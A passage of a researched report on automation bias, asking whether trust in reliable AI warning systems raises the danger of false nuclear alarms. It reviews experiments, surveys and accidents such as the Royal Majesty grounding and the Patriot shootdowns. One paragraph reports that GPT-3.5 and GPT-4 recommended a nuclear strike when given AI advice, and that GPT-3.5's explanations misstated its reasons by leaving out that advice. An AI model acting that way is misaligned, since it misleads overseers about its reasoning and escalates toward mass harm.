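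The pairs shared one screen, and the second student also had to solve multiplication problems. Their results are a fair warning for a command post where everyone watches the same display, but they apply less to the Cold War network, where people at separate command posts could compare data that had reached them by different routes.

### Reliability and the degree of automation

A machine's reliability is how often it is right, and its degree of automation is how much of the work it does. A radar screen that shows every nearby aircraft has a low degree of automation, and a system that orders the pilot to climb has a high one. Either could be very reliable or very unreliable. People often confuse the two because engineers tend to give more work to machines that perform well.

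In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments. They found that with a higher degree of automation, where machines do more of the work, people performed better while the machines worked properly but worse when they failed. Wickens (2021) explains this finding in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* and calls it the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

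The proposed explanation is that people who do less of the work lose track of what is happening. Wickens acknowledges that this loss of awareness was a weak but statistically significant effect in the pooled data, and that the correlation does not prove it caused the poor performance.

An experiment with a simulated NASA robot arm separates the degree of automation from its reliability well. People moved the arm by hand, by hand with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours and completed six successful trials. On the seventh, the researchers supplied wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning that should have sounded when the arm came too close to an obstacle also failed. People did best with the autopilot on normal trials but worst with it on the seventh. The guidance line helped on normal trials and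 did little harm when it was wrong. The line and the autopilot had been equally reliable until then, so reliability cannot explain the difference.

In Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), 18 people matched enemy targets with weapons in a simulated command task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some versions of the aid only organized the relevant information, while others recommended a choice. When the 80% reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organized information. When the 60% reliable aid was wrong, both kinds of support reduced accuracy. People may examine a recommendation less closely once the aid has usually been right, while organized information still leaves them to make the decision.

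In 2017, the engineer Mica Endsley called the combined problem the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know enough to take over when it fails.

In missile warning, better sensors and more automated analysis are therefore separate changes. A satellite that mistakes sunlight for missiles less often is more reliable but leaves the analyst's job much the same. Software that merges satellite and radar data and announces an attack takes over part of that job. The lumberjack effect is a reason to worry about such software even if it is no more reliable than the analysts it replaces, but it is not evidence that better sensors would make crews careless.

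#### Whether experts in real control rooms fall as hard

Most participants in these experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks for a few hours. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no lumberjack effect among expert operators doing realistic work in a simulator that reproduced a nuclear plant's control room.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, a trade-off in which people do better in normal operation but worse after a failure. If extra automation does not change normal performance, as their title implies, there is little reason to expect worse performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected most of this five-point critique in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept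 their skeptical conclusion. They went further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioning whether models based on the amount of automation predict enough to guide the design of complex workplaces.

The simulator study is good evidence that the effect is not universal. Experts know what a healthy plant looks like, and in a full control room they can check many other instruments. Missile warning crews have similar advantages. But experts are scarce and their simulator time is expensive, so studies like this tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect.

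Air traffic control research suggests otherwise. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart, although the simulation was simpler than a working control center. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a maneuver that would send one aircraft toward another. Participants resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure, though the drop was much smaller when a display showed the aircraft's altitudes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

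These results suggest that expertise and extra instruments reduce the effect but do not reliably remove it. The plant operators probably did well partly because they had separate displays, and crews who lost theirs when new software arrived would lose that advantage.

### When operators stop listening

*Humans and Automation*, an influential paper from 1997, distinguishes *misuse*, which is relying on a machine too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it. It identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attributes many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger was. After too many false alarms, people may ignore the system or turn it off, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect.

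This effect supports Miller's assumption that a record of false alarms makes people less likely to act on the next alarm. In the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, for instance, most students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. But the effect also supports the opposing view that distrust is a poor safeguard, since people ignore true warnings along with false ones.

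How much that matters depends on what happens when people ignore a true warning. A pilot who ignores a true collision alarm may die within seconds, but a president who doubts a true warning of nuclear attack could still retaliate later with submarines. Studies of cockpit alarms often treat an ignored true alarm as the outcome to avoid. That judgment does not fully apply to nuclear launches, but it applies better to precautions such as moving leaders to safety, which help only if people take them early.

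The cry-wolf effect also varies between settings. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues summarize earlier research on alerts as showing that false alarms disrupt people's use of a machine more than misses do. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, instead found that controllers did marginally worse with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms. In the driving studies mentioned earlier, drivers complied about equally often with warnings that had different false-alarm rates.

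Rovira and Parasuraman also found a possible benefit of imperfect automation. Controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, and did significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. But those with the imperfect version felt more confident of doing the job without it. This confidence may matter when someone has to overrule a machine. Petrov was an engineer, so he had reason to think he could judge a warning himself.

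People sometimes distrust a machine for reasons unrelated to its record. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found, in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice.

### AI advice that is usually right

The aids in these older experiments followed scripts. Doctors have since tested AI advice on diagnoses much closer to their normal work. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews several of these trials as part of an argument about nuclear safety regulation.

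In a recent randomized trial on chest pain, assistance from the language model GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. In a larger trial across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. Accurate advice improved their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased advice reduced it by 11.3 points.

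Each case with biased advice therefore did two and a half to four times as much harm as a case with accurate advice did good. If clinicians responded the same way to a mixture of accurate and biased advice, the AI would still improve their average accuracy as long as its advice was biased in fewer than about one case in five. Skitka's flight experiment showed the same pattern, but here the participants were professionals and the machine was of a different kind. The opposing view is right about average performance, but each error the AI makes does more harm than an occasional error would do to a doctor who otherwise worked unaided and kept checking.

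Stein reports other trials in which automated advice led clinicians to change a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. When researchers deliberately gave residents inaccurate computer readings of heart traces, the residents' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Experts were generally less vulnerable than novices but still made both errors.

Explanations did little to help in the trial with written cases. When the biased AI explained its advice, clinicians' accuracy was still 9.1 points below its original level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice without an explanation. This matters for the Defense Innovation Unit's requirement that missile warning software show its reasoning. The reasoning may help an analyst who has time to examine it, but it does not ensure that anyone will catch an error.

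Fluent explanations could even make operators less likely to check. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review from October 2026, argues that people put less effort into thinking of other interpretations when they are given a coherent recommendation, particularly one from a language model. It also reports that wrong AI prompts in radiology and pathology lead doctors to see disease that isn't there more often and to abandon correct diagnoses. Those are the medical errors most similar to believing a false alarm about an attack.

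The clinical trials do not show that a long record of success caused the errors. Clinicians working through a set of test cases have little time to learn how reliable the AI is. They may have followed it because they already expected software to be competent, or because checking took effort. Kania's concern that people bring a habit of trusting algorithms to new machines fits these results at least as well as Miller's concern about an earned reputation. If habit is the main cause, keeping a warning system slightly unreliable would offer little protection.

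Stein expects a good record to make things worse over time. People learn that an aid is right 95% of the time and that checking is usually unnecessary, which the review calls *learned carelessness*. The aid's most serious errors may come after people have learned this.

A machine's track record can also mislead people because its errors are not evenly spread. *Transparent systems, opaque results* is a 2025 study of software that advised people how to avoid collisions between ships. The researchers programmed the software to make more errors on harder problems, where the safer direction to turn was less obvious. They considered this realistic for imperfect automation.

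If nine-tenths of cases are easy, an aid that is right 99% of the time on easy cases and 59% of the time on hard ones is right 95% of the time overall. A user who has seen mostly easy cases will expect it to be right almost every time. That trust is most misplaced in hard cases, where the user is also least able to tell that the advice is wrong. Operators could come to trust a missile warning system in the same way because it correctly identifies routine space launches every day, and then face an event it was not built to recognize.

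### From errors every few minutes to errors every few years

The students in Skitka's experiment encountered 12 errors by the aid in about 67 minutes, or one every five and a half minutes. A warning system that raised one false alarm every ten years would make errors nearly a million times less often. No experiment can reproduce such a low error rate, and the effect of reliability may not be linear over so large a range.

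Experiments on a machine's first failure, including Bailey's study of a single failure and the studies of the robot arm and the air traffic aid, come closest to a rare false alarm because participants have seen the machine work perfectly until then. They suggest that people are poorly prepared for an error after a clean record. But the experiments lasted only hours or days, too short to show the effects of staff turnover, forgotten training or years of service without an alarm. A warning officer's skills could decline much further, though the officer would also have regular exercises, written procedures and colleagues whose job is to question the report.

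The laboratory results also give more support to the claim that each false alarm becomes more dangerous than to the claim that total danger rises. Students followed 65% of wrong instructions from an aid that was right 94% of the time. Even if a more reliable aid led them to follow every wrong instruction, that share would rise only about 1.5-fold. Cutting the number of errors by more than about a third would then still reduce the number of mistaken actions.

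In the earlier break-even example, by contrast, the share of false alarms that people acted on had to grow more than a thousandfold before the more reliable system became more dangerous. No laboratory experiment described here has measured a change of that kind, because researchers cannot run 100,000 false alarms to observe the one that a person believes. The experiments apply more directly to quick, reversible precautions, which people take often enough for researchers to count.

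The participants also had much better reasons to believe their machines than an officer would have to believe a nuclear alarm. The flight aid's instructions were usually right, so following them without checking was a sensible shortcut in a task with trivial consequences. A quiet nuclear warning system is considered reliable mostly because it stays silent, so an officer could rely on the silence without believing the alarm.

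Operators could lose sight of that distinction in daily work. If new software correctly identified nearly every launch among thousands of routine detections, its crew would have good reason to believe its reports of launches. They would not have the same reason to believe its reports of an attack, which depend on judging where the missile is going and why someone fired it. A display that combined both judgments into a single verdict would encourage the crew to trust the software's attack assessments because of its record on launches, even though it had no record of assessing attacks.

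## Experiments with military and nuclear decisions

Most laboratory studies of automation involve gauges, engine fires or air traffic, but in a few, people made military or nuclear decisions with an AI's help. The stakes were still imaginary, but one of these experiments is the closest to a direct test of Nina Miller's argument because it compared an AI that had never made a mistake with one that had.

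### A simulated crisis with North Korea

Tao Burga ran this experiment for an honors thesis at Brown University, where he studied behavioral decision sciences, according to the research institute IAPS. He summarized it in *AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the online discussion site EA Forum.

The 113 participants worked through five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. An indicator might show nothing unusual, or that North Korean communications had suddenly gone almost silent, perhaps because the military had moved to secure channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a preemptive strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

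One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Burga had manipulated its output. For one of these groups, the assessments roughly matched what happened in all four crises. For the other, the AI failed once, when it gave an unreasonably high risk for a crisis that looked safe.

In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked low-risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike.

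| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| AI that had never erred | 31.4% |
| AI that had erred once | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

People who had seen the AI fail launched about as often as people who had no AI, and its forecast did not significantly change their estimates of the risk. People whose AI had always been right raised their estimates, even though the indicators they saw pointed to a lower risk.

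Participants' decisions followed their risk estimates closely, and they tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%, a very low threshold for a nuclear strike. This resembles the fixed-threshold rule, under which a small change in belief can produce a sudden change in behavior. The AI's estimate of 67% was just above the threshold, so a person who simply adopted it would probably launch.

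### Whether fewer errors would make up for the extra trust

The result supports the claim that each false alarm is more dangerous when it comes from a machine with a clean record. But the total danger rises only if the share of false alarms that people act on grows by a larger factor than the number of false alarms falls. Here that share rose from 9.1% to 31.4%, a factor of about 3.4. On these figures, an AI that cut false alarms by more than that factor would lead to fewer mistaken launches, despite the extra trust. A tenfold cut would reduce mistaken launches by about two-thirds.

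The factor of 3.4 is very uncertain because so few people launched. The percentages are consistent with launches by 11 of 35 people in the first group, 4 of 44 in the second and 3 of 34 in the third. The true factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 10.

Some of the people who launched after the AI's warning would presumably have done so anyway, since nearly 9% launched without any AI. Compared with the group that had no AI, the warning added about 23 percentage points to the launch rate when the AI had a clean record, but only 0.3 points when it had erred once.

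If the flawed AI's warning had almost no effect, even a very large cut in false alarms might not make up for the extra trust in the flawless one. But given random variation, the true effect could be as large as about 13 points, in which case halving the number of false alarms would be enough. The experiment is good evidence that a clean record increased trust, but it can't show how much more reliable a system would have to be to make up for that increase.

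### How far the result applies to warning officers

Two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 7% had expertise in nuclear security, and 9% had some connection to the military. Their average age was 27. Burga tested them on a single crisis scenario, so the result may depend on its details.

The participants also had little experience with the AI. They saw it make four correct assessments in about seven minutes, while a warning crew might work with the same system for years. But those assessments were of nuclear crises, and no warning officer has seen a system assess four nuclear crises correctly.

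The AI failure that one group saw was unusually relevant to the fifth crisis, because both times the AI overstated the danger of a crisis that looked safe. People who had seen a different kind of mistake, such as a missed attack, might not have become so skeptical of the AI's warnings.

Unlike a satellite alarm, which reports missiles already in the air, the AI's message forecast what North Korea would do and recommended a strike. A second sensor, such as radar, can contradict a report of missiles within minutes, but it cannot show that a government has decided not to attack. The explicit recommendation may also have discouraged people from checking the indicators.

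Burga gives reasons why people might trust an AI less or more in a real crisis. Leaders might check its assessment more carefully when millions of lives were at stake, and they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress, the AI might draw on thousands of indicators that nobody had time to read, and years of good performance might make a failure hard to imagine.

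Burga also gave the survey to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the flawless AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators themselves as alarming and did not mention the advice. Both models are several generations old, so their launch rates are weak evidence about current models. But the result is a reason to test whether a second program would catch the first one's false alarms before relying on it as a check.

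### Advice from a machine or a human analyst

Burga did not test a group that received the same advice from a person, so his participants might have followed a human expert just as readily. Horowitz and Kahn made this comparison in a large survey experiment, though with a much less dramatic decision.

The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants first did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still going on. The suggestions were right or wrong at random,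 whatever the description.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised this rate by about 1.7 percentage points for an AI and 1.6 for a human analyst. People changed their answers more often for the human than for the AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but the order reversed when it was described as still in testing. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to follow any adviser described as competent.

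The description of how well tested the system was mattered mainly to people who already viewed AI favorably. People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to it.

People's skill at the task also affected how much they relied on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every practice round right. The most skilled participants also responded more to the AI's description than less skilled participants did. They changed their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16% when it was described as untested.

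The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Background was measured by an index that combines what people knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognize its limits.

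The differences are modest, and the researchers measured people's backgrounds instead of assigning them, so something else about these people could explain the pattern. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used the advice better. The share of their changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

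### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

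Both groups followed wrong advice much less often than the students in Skitka's flight experiment, who followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. One likely reason is that the cadets and the public had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Some had also already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, so they could not switch to it.

The cadets were cautious, but they still changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). For the matched members of the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. The paper's summary table gives overall rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio between the two conditions is probably more reliable than the exact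 percentages.

The cadets were therefore nearly twice as likely to follow advice from a system described as tested. If the same were true of false alarms, a tested system would have to cut them by almost half for people to act on the same number as before. That is much easier than the thousandfold reduction in the earlier invented example, but the cadets were identifying aircraft in a survey, not deciding whether to start a war.

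Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they did not test this. The cadets also scored 77% during practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but the surveys were also three years apart, and interest in AI grew a great deal in that time.

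The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as distrust of algorithms. That figure is hard to interpret because, based on the number of trials, it appears to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

### Senior officers and wargame teams

Cadets have not yet commanded troops or worked in a headquarters. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most aged 36 to 55. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions differed at random in nine features, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

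On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for AI with the greatest precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more when people shared control of it (0.68) than when it operated fully autonomously (0.59). Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

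These answers suggest that precision makes officers trust AI more, but not completely. But Lushenko measured what officers said about a technology on paper, not what they did with its advice, and the engine-fire experiment with airline pilots showed how much the two can differ.

Wargames come closer to real behavior because players have to agree on a decision. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 48 teams advised an imaginary US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The 214 players had backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government and academia. An American carrier group had a new AI system that could choose targets and fire at them, and each team had to recommend how much of the targeting and firing to leave to the AI. The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the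 time in testing, and told others 95% to 99%.

Neither the system's stated accuracy nor the crew's level of training significantly affected what the teams recommended. If reliability alone persuaded experts to hand over decisions, the teams with the better system should have given it more freedom. But if the teams were split evenly, each group had only about 24, so Lamparth and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The players were also choosing rules for a weapon in advance, not deciding whether to believe a particular warning from it.

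### Records, descriptions and experience

The studies varied different things, which may explain part of why their results differ.

| Study | What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burga | The AI's record in four earlier crises | 113 people, mostly non-experts | 31.4% launched after a clean record, 9.1% after one error |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Described testing | 9,000 adults | AI advice changed answers 1.7 percentage points more often if well tested |
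| Horowitz and Kahn | The user's background in AI | The same adults | 20% changed their answers with least background, 25% at the peak, 16% with most |
| Kahn and colleagues | Described testing | 236 cadets | 8.5% changed their answers if the adviser was well tested, 4.6% if not |
| Lushenko | Described precision | Senior officers | Stated trust of 0.70 at the highest precision, 0.59 at moderate precision |
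| Lamparth and colleagues | Described accuracy | 48 expert teams | No significant effect |

The largest difference appeared when people saw whether the machine had been right. The decisions and measures differ too much to prove that experience matters more than description, but it seems plausible that watching an AI mistake a safe situation for a nuclear attack affects people more than reading that it is still in testing.

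Burga's experiment does not show whether the clean record created the trust. No group first encountered the AI in the fifth crisis, so participants may have trusted it from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it fail. That would fit Kania's concern about habit. It would also mean that an officer in Petrov's position might not be wary of an AI system just because it was new. People would still trust a reliable system more than one that had visibly failed, as Miller argues, but they might trust an untested system as much as the reliable one.

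In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the people with the most background in AI in general relied on it the least, which suggests that technically trained officers like Petrov might be harder to mislead. But none of these studies followed people who had worked with the same system for years, so they can't show whether such experience would make an officer more critical or more complacent.

A crew would hear a new warning system described before it had a track record, and the cadets' results show how such a description could mislead careful people. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the testing is informative, but in the experiment it was not, because the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. Officers told that a warning system had passed every test would have the same reason to trust it, although no test could have included a real nuclear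 attack.

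## Accidents in which people trusted a wrong machine

Accident investigators can study people who worked with the same machine for months or years before it failed, which the experimenters could not do. Their cases can show where people's trust came from and why they did not use the evidence against the machine. But the cases are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the voyages on which a trusted machine was right, so we can't tell from them how often trust leads to disaster or whether a less trusted machine would have done more harm.

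### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the clear, calm evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes that lead to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

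*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces the error to the first hour of the voyage, when the cable to the antenna of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver lost its satellite signals and switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. This estimate did not allow for wind or current. The autopilot steered by it just as it had steered by the satellite position, and an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship further off course for more than 33 hours.

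The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and displaying the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where officers spent most of their watch, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The officers knew what the letters meant, and they read the ship's position from the same screen every hour to plot it on a chart, but they testified that they never saw the letters.

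They had several more chances to notice the error on the last evening.

| Time on June 10 | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:45 p.m. | Radar showed an object where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the shipping lanes, but glare hid it from view | He assumed it was that buoy; it was probably one marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes |
| About 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
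| About 8:42 p.m. | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship near the *Royal Majesty*'s true position | Nobody acted on the call, which did not sound urgent |
| About 9:45 p.m. | The second officer had not seen the next buoy | He told the captain that he had |
| After 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

At 10:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly. The captain ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar set to a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond. The second officer could have made the same check hours earlier by changing the range on his own radar.

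### Checks that all used the same data

The officers thought they were checking the ship's position. They plotted it by hand every hour, and the captain looked at the chart and the radar map whenever he visited the bridge. The autopilot also compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and would sound a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 meters.

None of these checks could reveal the error. The positions the officers plotted by hand came from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the position on the radar map. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two estimates calculated from the same speed and heading, so they agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted.

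The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land rather than satellites, and it showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers, since officers who did so regularly should not have missed the difference. The second officer said he treated Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed, but he did not know that GPS had failed.

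Officers in November 1979 were in a better position than the *Royal Majesty*'s crew because some of them had sensor data that did not come through NORAD's display. If they had all been looking at copies of that display, they would have agreed with one another as readily as the ship's instruments did.

### How far a good record explains the officers' trust

The ship's navigation system had been highly reliable, and the officers' testimony suggested that they considered GPS better than their other instruments. The NTSB concluded that they "may have believed" its record made the traditional practice of using two independent sources unnecessary. Miller's argument predicts this pattern. The autopilot's manufacturer had also warned in the manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

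The record was too short to justify giving up the second source. The NTSB says it covered three and a half years, though the ship had entered service only three years before the accident. Even three years without an undetected failure would rule out only failure rates above about one a year, by the rule of three.

The GPS position had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes at a time, and the crew called this "chopping". When it happened, the radar map would jump around and the autopilot's position alarm usually sounded. The cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995 to fix the problem, and the crew complained much less afterwards.

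Chopping was a known fault that might have kept the officers wary, but it may instead have taught them that a GPS failure is easy to recognize. The NTSB suggests that they probably saw no reason for suspicion on this voyage because the map did not jump and the alarm did not sound. They had come to depend on an alarm that was meant only as a backup to reading the receiver's screen. Psychologists call this a *primary/backup inversion*. The NTSB also saw it in a 1987 airliner crash in Michigan, in which the pilots apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position of the wing flaps themselves.

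Seeing a machine make errors may therefore protect people only against similar errors. In Burga's experiment, the participants who doubted the AI's false warning had already seen it make the same kind of mistake. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen noisy failures before they encountered a silent one.

A long record of reliability also explains some officers' behavior better than others'. The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship. The displays showed the ship on course, so he did not confirm which buoy he had seen. But the second officer, who dismissed the most evidence, had joined the ship on May 1 and had stood watch alone for only about three weeks, so he had not spent years watching the system work. He may have learned to trust it from his colleagues or brought the habit with him, as Kania's version of the argument would suggest.

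Skitka's students seem mainly to have failed to look at other evidence, but the second officer received such evidence and explained it away. When investigators asked why he had reported seeing the missing buoy, he said that the GPS showed the ship on course and that the buoy might not have appeared on radar. A convincing display can therefore mislead someone who has already heard evidence against it.

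The accident is still an imperfect model of a false nuclear alarm. The officers were at ease because no alarm had sounded, whereas a warning of an attack would interrupt everyone's routine and give them an obvious question to investigate. On the other hand, the officers had a day and a half to find the error, while a warning crew would have minutes.

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the crew's trust in the bridge equipment, but also poor training, the equipment's design and the second officer's failure to act on what he knew. Better engineering could have prevented the accident without making anyone more suspicious. For example, the autopilot could have compared GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed.

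### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system misidentified coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides its own missiles to intercept them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines why Patriot's operators trusted the system.

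Patriot can work with different amounts of human involvement. In manual mode, operators decide whether each object on the radar is friendly or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal. In semiautomatic mode, Patriot identifies the threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode, and the rules required a human to decide whether to attack. The operator did not catch the system's error and approved an attack on a misidentified target.

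The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. As Kahn and colleagues report, the board blamed a series of failures, "some human and some machine". It found that the operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default.

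Acting quickly made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave operators very little time, but it was much more dangerous when friendly aircraft were nearby. Suppose friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by 1,000 to one, and a system detects every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Half of the missiles it reports will then be friendly aircraft. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator needs to consider what is likely to be in the sky as well as how often the machine is right.

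Critics quoted in the CSET study said that the Army's training emphasized "rote drills" over judgment, and that operators learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question.

Kahn and colleagues also attribute this trust partly to Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. But that war was 12 years earlier, and many operators in 2003 would have known about it only by reputation. Patriot had also become famous for firing at Iraqi Scud missiles, and success at that gave operators little reason to trust it with the different task of telling a friendly aircraft from an enemy missile.

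It is harder to tell what evidence these operators overlooked than in the *Royal Majesty* case. The CSET study does not describe what their screens showed, and the Defense Science Board's criticism of the displays suggests the relevant information may have been hard to see or use. The study also does not say whether the crews knew before the war that Patriot could misidentify aircraft.

By the second shootdown, however, a Patriot battery had already destroyed a friendly aircraft in the same campaign. It is unclear whether the second crew had heard about this. Discovering a flaw helps prevent accidents only if operators hear about it and have the time and authority to act on their doubts.

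### The Navy's Aegis system

The Navy uses a similar air-defense system, Aegis, differently. Aegis can also identify targets and fire automatically, but the Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several sailors work on identifying an aircraft and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may not be working properly.

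The two systems do much the same job, so the comparison suggests that an organization's rules and training can affect how much people trust a machine, whatever its reliability. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the Army and Navy also work in different places and face different threats.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend.

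Kahn and colleagues conclude that people can misread a machine or fail to trust it appropriately even when their training has made them skeptical. The training manual is weak evidence for this, because it appeared three years after the shootdown and cannot show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The stress of the battle may explain the error better than general distrust of Aegis. Either way, the passengers might have survived if the crew had believed Aegis.

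The manual also shows that doubt does not always make people cautious. It tells sailors to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the aircraft has not given the correct identification signal, so a sailor who suspects that the equipment is faulty could still end up firing. The effect of doubt depends on what people are supposed to do when they are unsure. American procedures for nuclear warning are safer in this respect because launching is never the default and the president can wait, whereas an air-defense crew that waits may lose its ship.

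Misidentification is still a problem for the Navy. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### The report about a Chinese ship

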